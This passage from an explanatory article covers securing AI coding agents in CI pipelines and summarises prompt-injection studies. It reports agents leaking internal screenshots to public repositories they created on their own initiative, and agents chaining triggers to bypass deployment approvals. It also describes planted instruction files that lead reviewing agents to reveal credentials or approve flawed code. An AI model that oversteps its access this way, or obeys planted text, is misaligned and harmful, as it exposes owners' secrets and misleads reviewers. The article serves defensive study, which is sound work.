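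Codex in the cloud has stricter defaults than Copilot, since OpenAI removes stored secrets and turns off internet access before the agent starts. Copilot keeps its secrets while it works and can reach the addresses on its list. A planted instruction could therefore make Copilot misuse a key that Codex would no longer have. The stricter defaults make some tasks harder, such as testing the shop's code against a supplier's ordering service. For that test, Codex would need internet access and a key supplied as an ordinary variable, and the key would be exposed for the whole task.

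### The published screenshots

Branch protection and required reviews on a company's own repositories don't stop agents from uploading files elsewhere. In the leak of more than 13,000 internal images that Glow reported, the agents used developers' accounts that were allowed to create public repositories and upload files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

Glow found the images in more than 900 repositories. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records to a new public repository under the developer's personal account. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. In several large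 organisations, the agent itself had found the tool.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5, using a private repository containing a version of Minesweeper. The agent said it had created a public repository because GitHub couldn't display images from a private one in a pull request's description. Glow considers this reasoning typical, but the public repositories it found are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

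Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor had saved the workaround as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features that were weeks or months from release. A saved skill repeats a mistake on every task, which is a good reason to review new skills as carefully as workflow files.

Glow advises companies to search the personal accounts of everyone who commits to their private repositories, including former employees. It also recommends configuring agents so that they can't work unattended, and putting the security team in charge of that configuration (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). A person who has to approve each command might notice that a new repository is public, but might also approve it out of habit. A token that covers only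 the company's repository and can't create others is more dependable, because GitHub would refuse any request to create or write to another repository. Copilot's cloud agent is already limited to making changes in the repository where its task began.

### What an approval covers

A reviewer on GitHub sees the lines that a pull request adds and removes, but what those lines do can depend on files that the pull request doesn't change. Suppose the shop's agent adds a line to a clean-up script that deletes old test orders. The line looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that an existing workflow runs the script every night against the real database.

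Files that an approved action depends on can also change after the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies approvals of deployments and of agents' commands. Systems often record these approvals against a single file or command. For example, the shop's lead developer might approve a deployment workflow that has Terraform create whatever a certain folder describes. If someone later edits the folder, the deployment changes even though the approved workflow file stays the same.

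Hossen defines a run's authority set as all the repository files the run is configured to read. An approval binds a file if it records the file's digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. An approval is sound if it binds every file in the authority set, and exact if it also binds nothing else. For the shop's deployment, an approval that binds only the workflow file is unsound, because it omits the Terraform folder. An approval that binds the whole repository is sound but not exact, so correcting a spelling mistake on the help page would invalidate it.

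The simplest remedy, which Hossen recommends wherever possible, is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit. For approvals that have to last through many commits, such as permission for an agent to keep using a deployment command, Hossen proposes binding the authority set. The program that checks the approval should compute the fingerprints itself and get the list of files from a source it can check, such as the inputs that the deployment tool reports or a list that the team keeps in the repository and reviews.

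The agent can suggest the list, but its suggestion isn't enough on its own. When Hossen had Codex and Claude Code produce such records, 59 of 62 covered every required file available to the agent. Two of the other three were for a Terraform deployment and left out all the Terraform files, and nothing in those records indicated that the files were missing.

This kind of approval also takes more of reviewers' time. Of 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, 542 (about one in ten) changed a file in the authority set and would have required a new approval. In 296 of those, the originally approved file hadn't changed, so checking only that file would have missed them. The exact share is uncertain because one repository accounts for 130 of the 296.

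Code-owner rules have the same weakness if they name too few files. If the lead developer owns only the deployment workflow, a pull request that edits the Terraform folder doesn't need the lead's approval. Assigning the folder to the lead closes most of the gap, but the rules would also have to name any relevant files elsewhere. In two of the three multi-file cases that Hossen gave the agents, one file lay outside the main folders. Even a sound approval covers only files in the repository. The runner's own software, the packages it downloads and the secrets it receives also affect the result of a run, and they need separate controls.

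## Build pipelines and their runners

A pipeline runs the repository's code with credentials that the code's author may not have. This lets every developer at the bicycle shop release a new checkout page without having the cluster password. It also lets coding agents reach production indirectly.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a developer at the shop merges an agent's change to the checkout page into the main branch. GitHub Actions then tests and deploys the shop, because a workflow file is set to run whenever that branch is updated. Other events can also start a workflow, such as a new pull request, a comment, a set time of day or a person pressing a button. By default, every user with write access to a GitHub repository can trigger its workflows.

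When someone pushes a commit, GitHub uses the workflow file in that commit. An agent can therefore edit the file on a side branch, push the branch, and have its version run before anyone reviews it. GitLab, another widely used code host, also reads the pipeline's instructions from the branch. On GitHub, workflows that run on a schedule or in response to comments use the version on the default branch, which is main at the shop.

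A workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job gets a runner. GitHub's own runners are usually new virtual machines that GitHub discards after the job. The job typically begins by copying the repository's code onto the runner with an action, a packaged step that anyone can publish. Workflows often refer to an action by a tag such as "v4", and the action's owner can later move that tag to different code. GitHub (2026) warns that the workflow can then run code its reviewers never saw, even though the team's own repository hasn't changed. In 2025 attackers moved the tags of a popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, to code that printed secrets in the logs of workflows that used the action.

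GitHub also issues the job a repository token. The workflow file can list the token's permissions, and GitHub then withholds any that the file leaves out. If the file lists none, a default setting applies, which may include write access. A permission can be quite narrow, such as the one GitHub (2026) added that only lets a job read alerts about vulnerable dependencies. By default, GitLab's job token instead takes its permissions from the user who started the pipeline, so the same job may be able to do more when a senior developer starts it.

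A GitHub job gets a stored secret only if the workflow references it. The shop's deployment job references the cluster credential, but the test job doesn't. GitLab passes a variable in the project's settings to every job unless the team restricts it, for example to protected branches.

The job may also restore a cache of files that an earlier job saved to avoid downloading them again. The job's network access depends on where the runner is. By default, GitHub's hosted runners can contact any outside address. Some companies host runners inside their own networks so that jobs can deploy to private systems, and Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* points out that this makes the runners part of the security boundary. An agent on such a runner could connect to the shop's internal order system, which an agent in a vendor's cloud normally couldn't reach.

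When the shop's job finishes, a new version of the website is running on the cluster. The job also leaves a log, and perhaps a cache and build products such as a packaged copy of the site. GitHub masks its stored secrets when they appear in a log, but it can miss one that a program prints in an altered form. In November 2026, GitHub began scanning the logs of completed runs for recognisable keys, as a public preview (GitHub, 2026). The scan finds a key only after it has been written to the log, so the team still has to rotate it.

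### Why a job is usually one trust domain

A trust domain is a set of programs that have no real protection from one another. The steps of a job usually form one, because they run on the same machine, under the same account and in the same folder. A testing tool installed in one step can change a file that the deployment step runs later. Giving the cluster credential only to the deployment step keeps it out of the earlier steps' environment variables, but if an earlier step has altered the deployment program, the altered program still gets the credential.

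If the shop adds an agent that writes release notes to its deployment job, the agent shares a machine with the deployment tool and its settings, even though it needs only a list of changes. Putting the agent in a separate job would give it its own runner, with different secrets and token permissions.

Separate jobs can still affect each other through the files they share. Until June 2026, some workflows that strangers could trigger could also write to the cache used by the main branch's workflows. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that an attacker who gained control of one could save altered files there, and a trusted job might later restore and run them with access to production secrets. GitHub now gives those workflows read-only access to that cache. A workflow's author can override this with the `cache-mode` setting, which can also reduce cache access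 for other jobs.

Build products can carry altered files in the same way, and so can a company's own runner if it keeps files between jobs. GitHub advises using isolated, single-use runners for privileged workflows that respond to pull requests.

### From editing code to changing production

Goel describes a development agent that runs in a sandbox but can trigger workflows and read their logs. The workflows run outside the sandbox, with production credentials and permission to deploy. Restricting the agent's own commands does not restrict those workflows.

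Besides editing the deployment script, the bicycle shop's agent might start a workflow that redeploys a chosen version of the shop's site. It might do this to find out why the last release failed, and put an old version online. It might also read a log that contains a key printed by a failing tool, and could then use the key directly. Goel adds that an agent can chain several permitted triggers and so bypass an approval that normally comes before a deployment.

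In Goel's pipeline scenario, a policy check between the agent and the pipeline stopped all the leaks, and the agent still completed every task. It also finished sooner, because it made fewer exploratory tool calls. But a real company's deployment scripts have legitimate reasons to use secrets and contact outside services, so a check there would have to handle harder cases.

If the shop stores its cluster credential as an ordinary repository secret, an edited workflow on any branch can read it. GitHub lets a team store secrets in an environment instead, which is a named destination such as "production" with its own rules. The shop could allow only the main branch to use the production environment and require a person to approve each deployment. The job would then wait for approval before it received the environment's secrets. GitHub has an option that prevents whoever started a deployment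 from approving it, which the shop would need if its agent uses a developer's login.

In July 2025, an outsider committed malicious code to the public repository of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. According to Amazon's security notice, the outsider used an overly permissive GitHub token in the extension's build configuration. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84, which reached users, but a syntax error kept the code from running. Amazon revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85. A read-only token would have been enough to build and test the extension, and it wouldn't have let the outsider commit anything.

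### Two triggers for pull requests

Open-source projects often test code from strangers before anyone has read it closely. GitHub has two triggers for workflows that respond to pull requests, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares them:

| For a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | From the pull request, so a stranger can edit it | From the project's default branch |
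| Code on the runner by default | The proposed code | The default branch's code |
| Repository token | Read-only | The project's own, which may allow writing |
| Other secrets | None | The project's and organisation's secrets are available |

A workflow triggered by `pull_request` can run a stranger's code, but that code has little to steal. A job triggered by `pull_request_target` has the project's privileges but runs only the project's own code, unless the workflow's author sets it to run other code. This trigger suits jobs such as labelling new pull requests, which need to write to the repository but don't need to run the proposed code.

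If an author has the privileged job fetch and run the fork's code, anyone who opens a pull request can run code with the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub names it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises. Authors often set the job up this way because the tests need a password for a private package store. They may not realise that the job runs outside code, since ordinary build and test commands also execute scripts and settings from the pull request.

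Workflows triggered by comments, or by the end of another workflow, can have the same flaw. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who warn that several triggers let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets. An agent in such a workflow is also exposed to prompt injection, even if the job never runs the stranger's code.

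The restrictions on forks don't cover an agent that pushes branches to the project's own repository. GitHub normally treats the agent's pull requests like a colleague's, so a `pull_request` workflow can receive secrets and a token with write access. GitHub reduces this risk for Copilot's cloud agent by holding its workflow runs by default. A team using another agent could have it propose changes from a fork, or keep important secrets in an environment that only the main branch can use.

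GitLab, by contrast, runs the pipeline for a fork's merge request (its equivalent of a pull request) in the fork's own project by default, with that project's variables. A member of the original project can choose to run it there instead, but should read the changes first because the code will have the original project's access.

### GitHub's safeguards in December 2026

In March 2026 GitHub published a security plan for Actions, with target dates. Some of the planned features have since become available, and GitHub has also made changes that weren't in the plan.

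| Safeguard | Announced in the March plan? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit token permissions | No, already existed | Available, but teams have to set them |
| Deployment approvals | No, already existed | Available, but teams have to set them up |
| Default-branch rule for `pull_request_target` | No | In effect since 8 December 2025 |
| Safer checkout | No | Released on 18 June 2026 and extended to older versions in July |
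| Workflow execution protections | Yes | Generally available, after a preview that began in June 2026 |
| Default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories | No, but it uses the execution protections | Scheduled for 2 December 2026 |
| Holds on suspicious runs | No | In effect since 28 July 2026, in public repositories |
| Dependency locking | Yes | Generally available since 28 October 2026 |
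| Scoped secrets | Yes | Not among the changes GitHub reported as shipped in July 2026 |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | Yes | Not among the changes GitHub reported as shipped in July 2026 |
| Egress firewall | Yes | In July 2026, a technical preview that only logged traffic |

Workflow authors can easily forget to set explicit token permissions, an old safeguard. GitHub's code scanning now flags workflows that lack them, along with other weaknesses. GitHub (2025) reports that during the scanner's preview, it found more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities of all kinds across more than 158,000 repositories. Not every automated finding is exploitable, so the total doesn't show how many projects were at risk.

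Before the December 2025 change, someone could direct a pull request at any branch, and `pull_request_target` would use that branch's workflow file. A project might have fixed a dangerous workflow on main but still have the old version on a forgotten branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* explains that the trigger now always uses the default branch. GitHub also changed environments' branch rules to check the code reference a job runs from. If the shop's production environment accepts only main, an ordinary pull request job can't use its secrets.

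In June 2026, GitHub released a safer version of checkout, the action that copies code onto the runner. By default, it won't fetch a fork's code in `pull_request_target` workflows or in some workflows that start when another one ends. A workflow author can override this with an option that has "unsafe" in its name, so reviewers can easily notice it. The change doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code by other means or those that respond to comments.

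GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older versions of the action on 16 July but postponed the change, which took effect on 20 July according to Main Branch, a newsletter by a GitHub developer advocate. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) adds that version 1 didn't receive the change. Workflows that refer to one exact release or commit also have to upgrade, so teams that had pinned a commit to protect themselves from moving tags didn't get the improvement automatically.

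**Who can start a run.** Workflow execution protections are rules that GitHub checks before a run begins. They specify which users, apps and events may trigger workflows. Because an administrator sets the rules outside the workflow file, an agent can't change them by editing that file. The shop could let an agent push code but not start workflows, or reserve manual deployments for its maintainers. As with reviews, a rule for the agent works only if the agent has its own identity.

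The default block on `pull_request_target` is one of these rules. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) moved the start from 2 November to 2 December and set two trial periods of two hours each, so that projects could see which workflows would fail. A public project that still needs the trigger can allow it for chosen workflows. The block doesn't apply to private repositories, so the shop would have to create its own rule if its repository is private.

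GitHub began holding suspicious workflow runs after attackers used stolen credentials to push malicious workflows. A held run starts only after a collaborator with write access approves it in an authenticated web session (GitHub, 2026). An agent that has only a token shouldn't be able to approve its own run this way, though one that controls a signed-in browser might. TechRepublic notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it recognises suspicious runs or how often it expects to be wrong. The holds are therefore useful as an extra check but hard to rely on.

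**Dependencies.** With dependency locking, a team records the exact commit of each action, and of any actions it depends on, in a lockfile. The workflow can keep a readable tag like "v4", but GitHub runs the recorded commit even if the tag moves. The lockfile is separate from the workflow file, although the March plan would have put the record inside it. Administrators can require a lockfile. GitHub (2026) cautions that locking an action doesn't show that it is safe, so a team still has to review it first.

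The lockfile covers actions, but the shop's job also downloads ordinary software packages. In October, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a package firewall for customers on its Enterprise Cloud plan. The firewall sits between runners or coding agents and the package registries, and can check for known malware and hold back very new releases. It protects only the machines a company has configured to use it, and is separate from the egress firewall in the March plan.

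Scoped secrets would tie a credential to a particular branch, environment or workflow, so an unexpected or altered workflow wouldn't receive it. The shop could then reserve the cluster credential for its reviewed deployment workflow. GitHub also plans to separate permission to manage secrets from permission to write code. At the time of the March plan, write access to a repository included both, so an agent using a developer's login might have been able to replace a secret as well as edit code.

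GitHub aimed to release the separate permission, and at least a preview of scoped secrets, within three to six months, but it included neither in its July account of completed improvements. Environments already provide some of the control that scoped secrets would, because a team can restrict them by branch and require approval.

**Outgoing traffic.** GitHub's planned egress firewall would let an organisation list the outside addresses that GitHub-hosted runners may contact and block the rest. It would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so even a program with full control of the runner couldn't turn it off. The July preview recorded outgoing traffic but did not yet block it, so it could help a team investigate a leak but not prevent one.

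A hosted runner with unrestricted outbound network access can send a stolen key anywhere, so GitHub mainly advises removing long-lived credentials from pipelines. A job can often exchange proof of its identity for a short-lived cloud credential instead. Agents sometimes need fewer stored credentials too. For example, GitHub now lets its Copilot command-line agent run in a pipeline with the job's own repository token, so the team no longer has to store a developer's personal token for it.

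## Studies of agents that read outsiders' text in pipelines

Suppose the bicycle shop publishes its frame-size calculator as an open-source project and has an agent review every pull request automatically. The agent reads everything strangers submit, including the description, the code and any other files. The pipeline job that runs it also holds a key for calling the model and usually a repository token for posting comments. A stranger can't use those credentials directly but may be able to influence how the agent uses them.

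*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action for Claude Code, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 that refer to Google's for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. These counts include workflows that only a project's own members can start.

### Live tests of five workflows

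Isbarov and colleagues tested such agents on GitHub itself. For each run, their program creates a new repository, installs a workflow, submits a contribution or issue with planted instructions, and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks the result, such as whether a credential appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned all the repositories and paid for the model calls, so they put no outside project at risk.

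The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent. Not every scenario fit every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations. In 15 of them, the attack worked against at least one of the models tested. The agent revealed a credential in 5 of the 10 combinations that tested for this, misjudged a contribution with a security flaw in 5 of 6, listed the owner's private repositories in 1 of 3, and ran up the owner's model bill in all 4.

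A pull request with the longest description GitHub allows cost the owner $1.11 if the agent did the extra work and $0.32 if it refused. The researchers estimate that a hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111.

Simulated tests gave very different results from real workflows. The researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task through three existing test systems that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, one simulator missed 10 and the other two missed all 14, mainly because the simulators don't reproduce the credentials on a real runner. Simulation can also exaggerate the danger. One attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account but couldn't start from an outsider's fork, because GitHub withholds information the workflow needs.

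### Descriptions and instruction files

Planted text that fails in a pull request's description can succeed in an instruction file, because the harness presents the description to the model as material to work on and the instruction file as guidance from the project's owner. When the agent reviews a pull request, the harness may load the instruction file from the proposed version of the code. A stranger could therefore give orders to the reviewing agent by adding an instruction file to a pull request for the frame-size calculator, before anyone at the shop has merged it.

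The table shows how many attacks worked against each model. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and two tests of Cline's agent.

| Model | Through a description or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
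| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack through a description or issue, but only two resisted those through instruction files. One of the two instruction-file attacks targeted a credential and the other targeted the agent's judgement. In the second, Claude overlooked a security flaw that it reported when the instruction file was absent. This kind of attack does not send a credential out of the runner, but it leaves the project with a favourable review of unsafe code.

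Newer models are not reliably safer. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted both instruction files, while the newest Gemini followed both. Each model faced only two attacks, and all three companies now have newer models, so the table is better evidence about instruction files as an attack channel than about which vendor to choose. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the vendors before publishing, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

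Two of the Claude attacks also worked on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. When the researchers put the attack text in the instruction file, it succeeded in every run on both sites. The same text failed in the description on GitLab, as it had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, text in the description extracted a token in all five runs and distorted the review in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they did not test this.

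### What five runs can establish

Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub the five runs of each scenario always had the same result. Five failures don't show that an attack never works, because an attack that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all five runs 59% of the time. A real attacker can also keep opening pull requests.

The researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of success rates reasonably compatible with the observed runs. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper limit of the range is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack with that success rate would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time. It would take 73 consecutive failures to bring the upper limit down to 5%.

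Five successes out of five are likewise compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. But a false "safe" result is more dangerous to a project than a false "unsafe" one, and an attack that works only half the time is still a serious problem.

The results also don't seem to depend on exact wording. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of the planted text for each of two attacks and ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in the instruction file and failed when placed in the description.

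### What each defence blocks and costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine scenarios that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting vulnerabilities, missing tests and outdated documentation, to see how much useful work each defence prevents.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Useful tasks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
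| Not storing the checkout credential | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Removing Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost set: the three defences above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost set plus author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Advice only: the agent can't merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The checkout action normally leaves the job's repository token on the runner so that later steps can use it. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this, so an agent that follows a planted instruction has no stored token to reveal. The researchers recommend the setting for every repository, with or without an agent, because it had no downside in their tests. But they tested only reviews, and a job that later pushes code would need another way to log in. The setting also doesn't protect the model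 provider's key, which the job holds separately.

**Restricting tools.** An agent without a general command shell couldn't carry out any of the tested credential thefts, including the theft of the provider's key. It also couldn't complete the one useful task that needed a shell. The restriction has no effect on attacks on the agent's judgement, because the agent can leave a flaw out of its review without using a tool.

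The tested instruction files were all in Markdown, a simple text format, so **deleting Markdown files** from the runner's copy of the contribution removes them before the harness can load them. Attacks through the description still work. This defence also hides legitimate documentation changes from the agent, and it depends on knowing which files the agent treats as instructions, which vendors keep adding to. Gemini CLI, for example, can also load custom commands from another type of file, which the researchers did not test. A team would have to check which files count as instructions each time it updates the agent.

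This low-cost set of three defences still allows an outsider to distort the review through the description, or to run up the bill with a long one. The combination completes as many useful tasks as tool restriction alone, so its parts probably fail on the same task. The researchers recommend this set as the baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work. Limiting the length of the text sent to the model would reduce the bill from long descriptions.

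The **author filter** starts the agent only for contributors on a trusted list. It stops all nine attacks because the test includes only attacks from outsiders. For the frame-size calculator, it would also stop the automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests that the shop wanted. Adding the low-cost set to the filter stops no more of these attacks and loses another useful task. The extra layers would matter if a trusted colleague copied in a file with planted instructions, or if such a file was already in the main branch.

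An agent that can comment but not merge can't put bad code into the main branch by itself. All nine attacks still reached their original goals, because the agent could reveal a credential or write a misleading review. A developer who trusts a favourable review might then merge the bad code.

A project can also require a maintainer's approval before the workflow starts. An approved run is as exposed as one that needed no approval, so the protection depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the contribution. The researchers did not score approval because it replaces automatic review with review on request.

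### Whether the checkout change helps

In June 2026 GitHub changed its checkout action so that, by default, it refuses to fetch a fork's code in certain privileged workflows. The tested Claude and Codex review workflows use the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which GitHub says is unchanged. The other Claude workflow responds to new issues and the Cline workflow responds to comments, and the change doesn't cover those events either.

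The change could affect only the Gemini workflow. Google's published example also uses `pull_request`, but Isbarov and colleagues switched it to the privileged `pull_request_target` so that the agent would have its model key when a pull request came from a fork. If that workflow fetches the fork's code with an updated checkout, the job should now fail before the agent can load the fork's instruction file. The researchers list the checkout version for the other four workflows but not for this one, so it is unclear whether the job would fail. The change wouldn't block text in the pull request's description, which reaches the agent without checkout.

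The need to switch Gemini's trigger also raises the question of whether the Claude and Codex results apply to pull requests from forks. GitHub normally withholds stored secrets from `pull_request` runs that come from forks, so those agents would have no key for calling their models. The results therefore apply most clearly to pull requests from branches inside the repository and to projects that have found a way to give the agent its key. A public project that keeps GitHub's usual limits on forks is at less risk than the attack counts suggest.

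### Who can start the agent

The live tests show what happens once an outsider's text reaches an agent, but they don't measure how many projects allow this. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 public workflows from 10,792 repositories for places where it could happen.

They began with the actions these workflows use. Of 1,033 actions that appeared to be AI-assisted, based on GitHub's marketplace or a keyword search, only 21 had an explicit check on who was calling them. A language model extracted this information from each action's settings and documentation. Two of the researchers checked 100 records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. The figure of 21 makes the situation look worse than it is, because almost a third of the 1,033 actions do not use a language model at all,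 and the most popular action, Anthropic's, is among the 21.

Next, the researchers built a program that reads workflow files without running them. It starts from text that an outsider controls, such as the title of an issue, and follows it through the workflow. It reports a problem if the text reaches the prompt of an agent that can act, or if the text influences a model's answer that a later script uses to change something. For example, the shop might have a model choose a label for each new issue and a script apply whatever the model answers. Even though the model has no tools, a stranger who influences its answer also influences what the script does.

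The program found such a path in 881 workflows. It then checked whether anything prevented an outsider from using the path:

| Effective guard | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Only in the action | 306 |
| Only in the workflow | 27 |
| In both | 29 |
| None found | 519 |

In total, 335 workflows had an effective guard in the action, such as a list of permitted callers, and 56 had one written by the workflow's author. Teams seem to rely heavily on the action's maker for this protection. Wang and colleagues conclude that actions should be restricted by default, with an explicit option for projects that want strangers to start the agent. Their definition of a guard excludes prompt lines that tell the model to ignore injected instructions.

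The researchers reviewed all 519 unguarded cases by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms, so 95.6% of the program's reports were correct. To look for cases the program had missed, they sampled 400 warnings that only other scanners had raised and found 13 genuine ones. They checked the workflow files carefully but did not attack the live projects, so some of the 496 workflows may be inactive or may use a model that would resist the attack.

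Most of the confirmed cases don't involve a coding agent. In 393 of them, the workflow used GitHub's `ai-inference`, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer. Comparing the confirmed cases with the number of workflows that use each action suggests how much a built-in check helps:

| Action | Built-in check on callers | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
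| Anthropic's Claude Code action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 (0.2%) |
| OpenAI's Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 (2.8%) |
| Anthropic's simpler base action | No | 227 | 20 (8.8%) |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 (12.7%) |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 (49.4%) |

The difference is large, but the check may not explain all of it. Projects often use `ai-inference` to summarise or label new issues, so it reads strangers' text, whereas many teams use Claude Code only on their own pull requests. The check also gives no protection when a team switches it off, as in OpenAI's own Codex repository, where a workflow for labelling issues allowed any user to start the agent.

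The likely harm also varies. In 391 of the 496 cases, an attacker could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label, a comment or an edit. In 307, the attacker could influence a command or another tool. A command on a runner that holds credentials can do much more harm than a false label on an issue.

Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized 187 in repositories that looked active, but 102 of these had no private channel for reporting a security problem. They sent formal reports for the other 85 and had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper. In 24 cases, the maintainers accepted the report or fixed the problem. Google also fixed the flaw in an official example workflow; other projects copy such examples.

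### Hidden instructions in 142.7 million items

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for actual attempts to exploit openings in workflows. Both work for Radware, a security vendor, but their results are less alarming than most such vendors' figures.

They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives. This text is almost always in HTML comments, which web pages don't display. Their collection covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. It includes all the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total, and the rest come from a less complete archive that goes back to August 2025.

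About 4.9 million items contained hidden text after a filter had removed routine markers left by software. Two language models in turn reduced these to 13,141 candidates. Well over half of the candidates contained only text from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 texts addressed to AI:

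| Purpose of the hidden text | Items |
|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 |
| Someone steers what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 |
| A project restricts or identifies contributors' agents | 345 |
| An attack on someone else's agent | 43 |

The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of those. The other 11 attacks were among items the model had rated less serious. Counts of prompt injections that rely on automatic labels alone could therefore be far too high. The census may also omit some attacks, because the researchers did not review items that the models had discarded.

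The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for some other purpose, and 8 were attempts to make it give a false verdict, such as approving an issue it should have held back. Eleven of the 16 came from a single account and were meant to get agents to promote that account's repositories.

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the tools or output fields of the project's own agent, which suggests the attacker had read the workflow. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove a flaw is real. Nakibly and Babo counted these six as attacks because the services can also receive real secrets.

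Maintainers rarely removed the planted text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online unchanged, some of them in closed issues. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. Simulated tools recorded each action the models requested without performing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, at least partly followed 8 of the attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus followed none. Seven of the eight successes were against an agent that sorts new issues. Teams often choose a cheap model for this job because it runs so frequently.

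Some of this resistance also left the legitimate task undone. Claude Opus gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet gave none to 16. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model followed any attack. Opus still gave no answer to 6 items and Sonnet to 4, which suggests that something in the visible text also kept them from answering.

Each model had only one attempt at each item, so the replay could have missed attacks that work only occasionally. Because the tools were imitations, an attack with several steps could not get past the first. The replay therefore tests whether a model starts to follow planted text, while the live tests on GitHub also include the credentials and restrictions of the surrounding job.

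**Filtering by author.** Removing all hidden text would stop these attacks but would also break the projects that use it to coordinate their own agents. The rate of this use per million new items grew fivefold between June and September 2026. The practice may create a new weakness, because anyone who can comment can type the same hidden markers. The researchers found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. They recommend removing outsiders' hidden text and keeping hidden text from the project's members and bots. For approvals, a label or status that only maintainers can set is safer than a comment.

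### Rare attempts and serious failures

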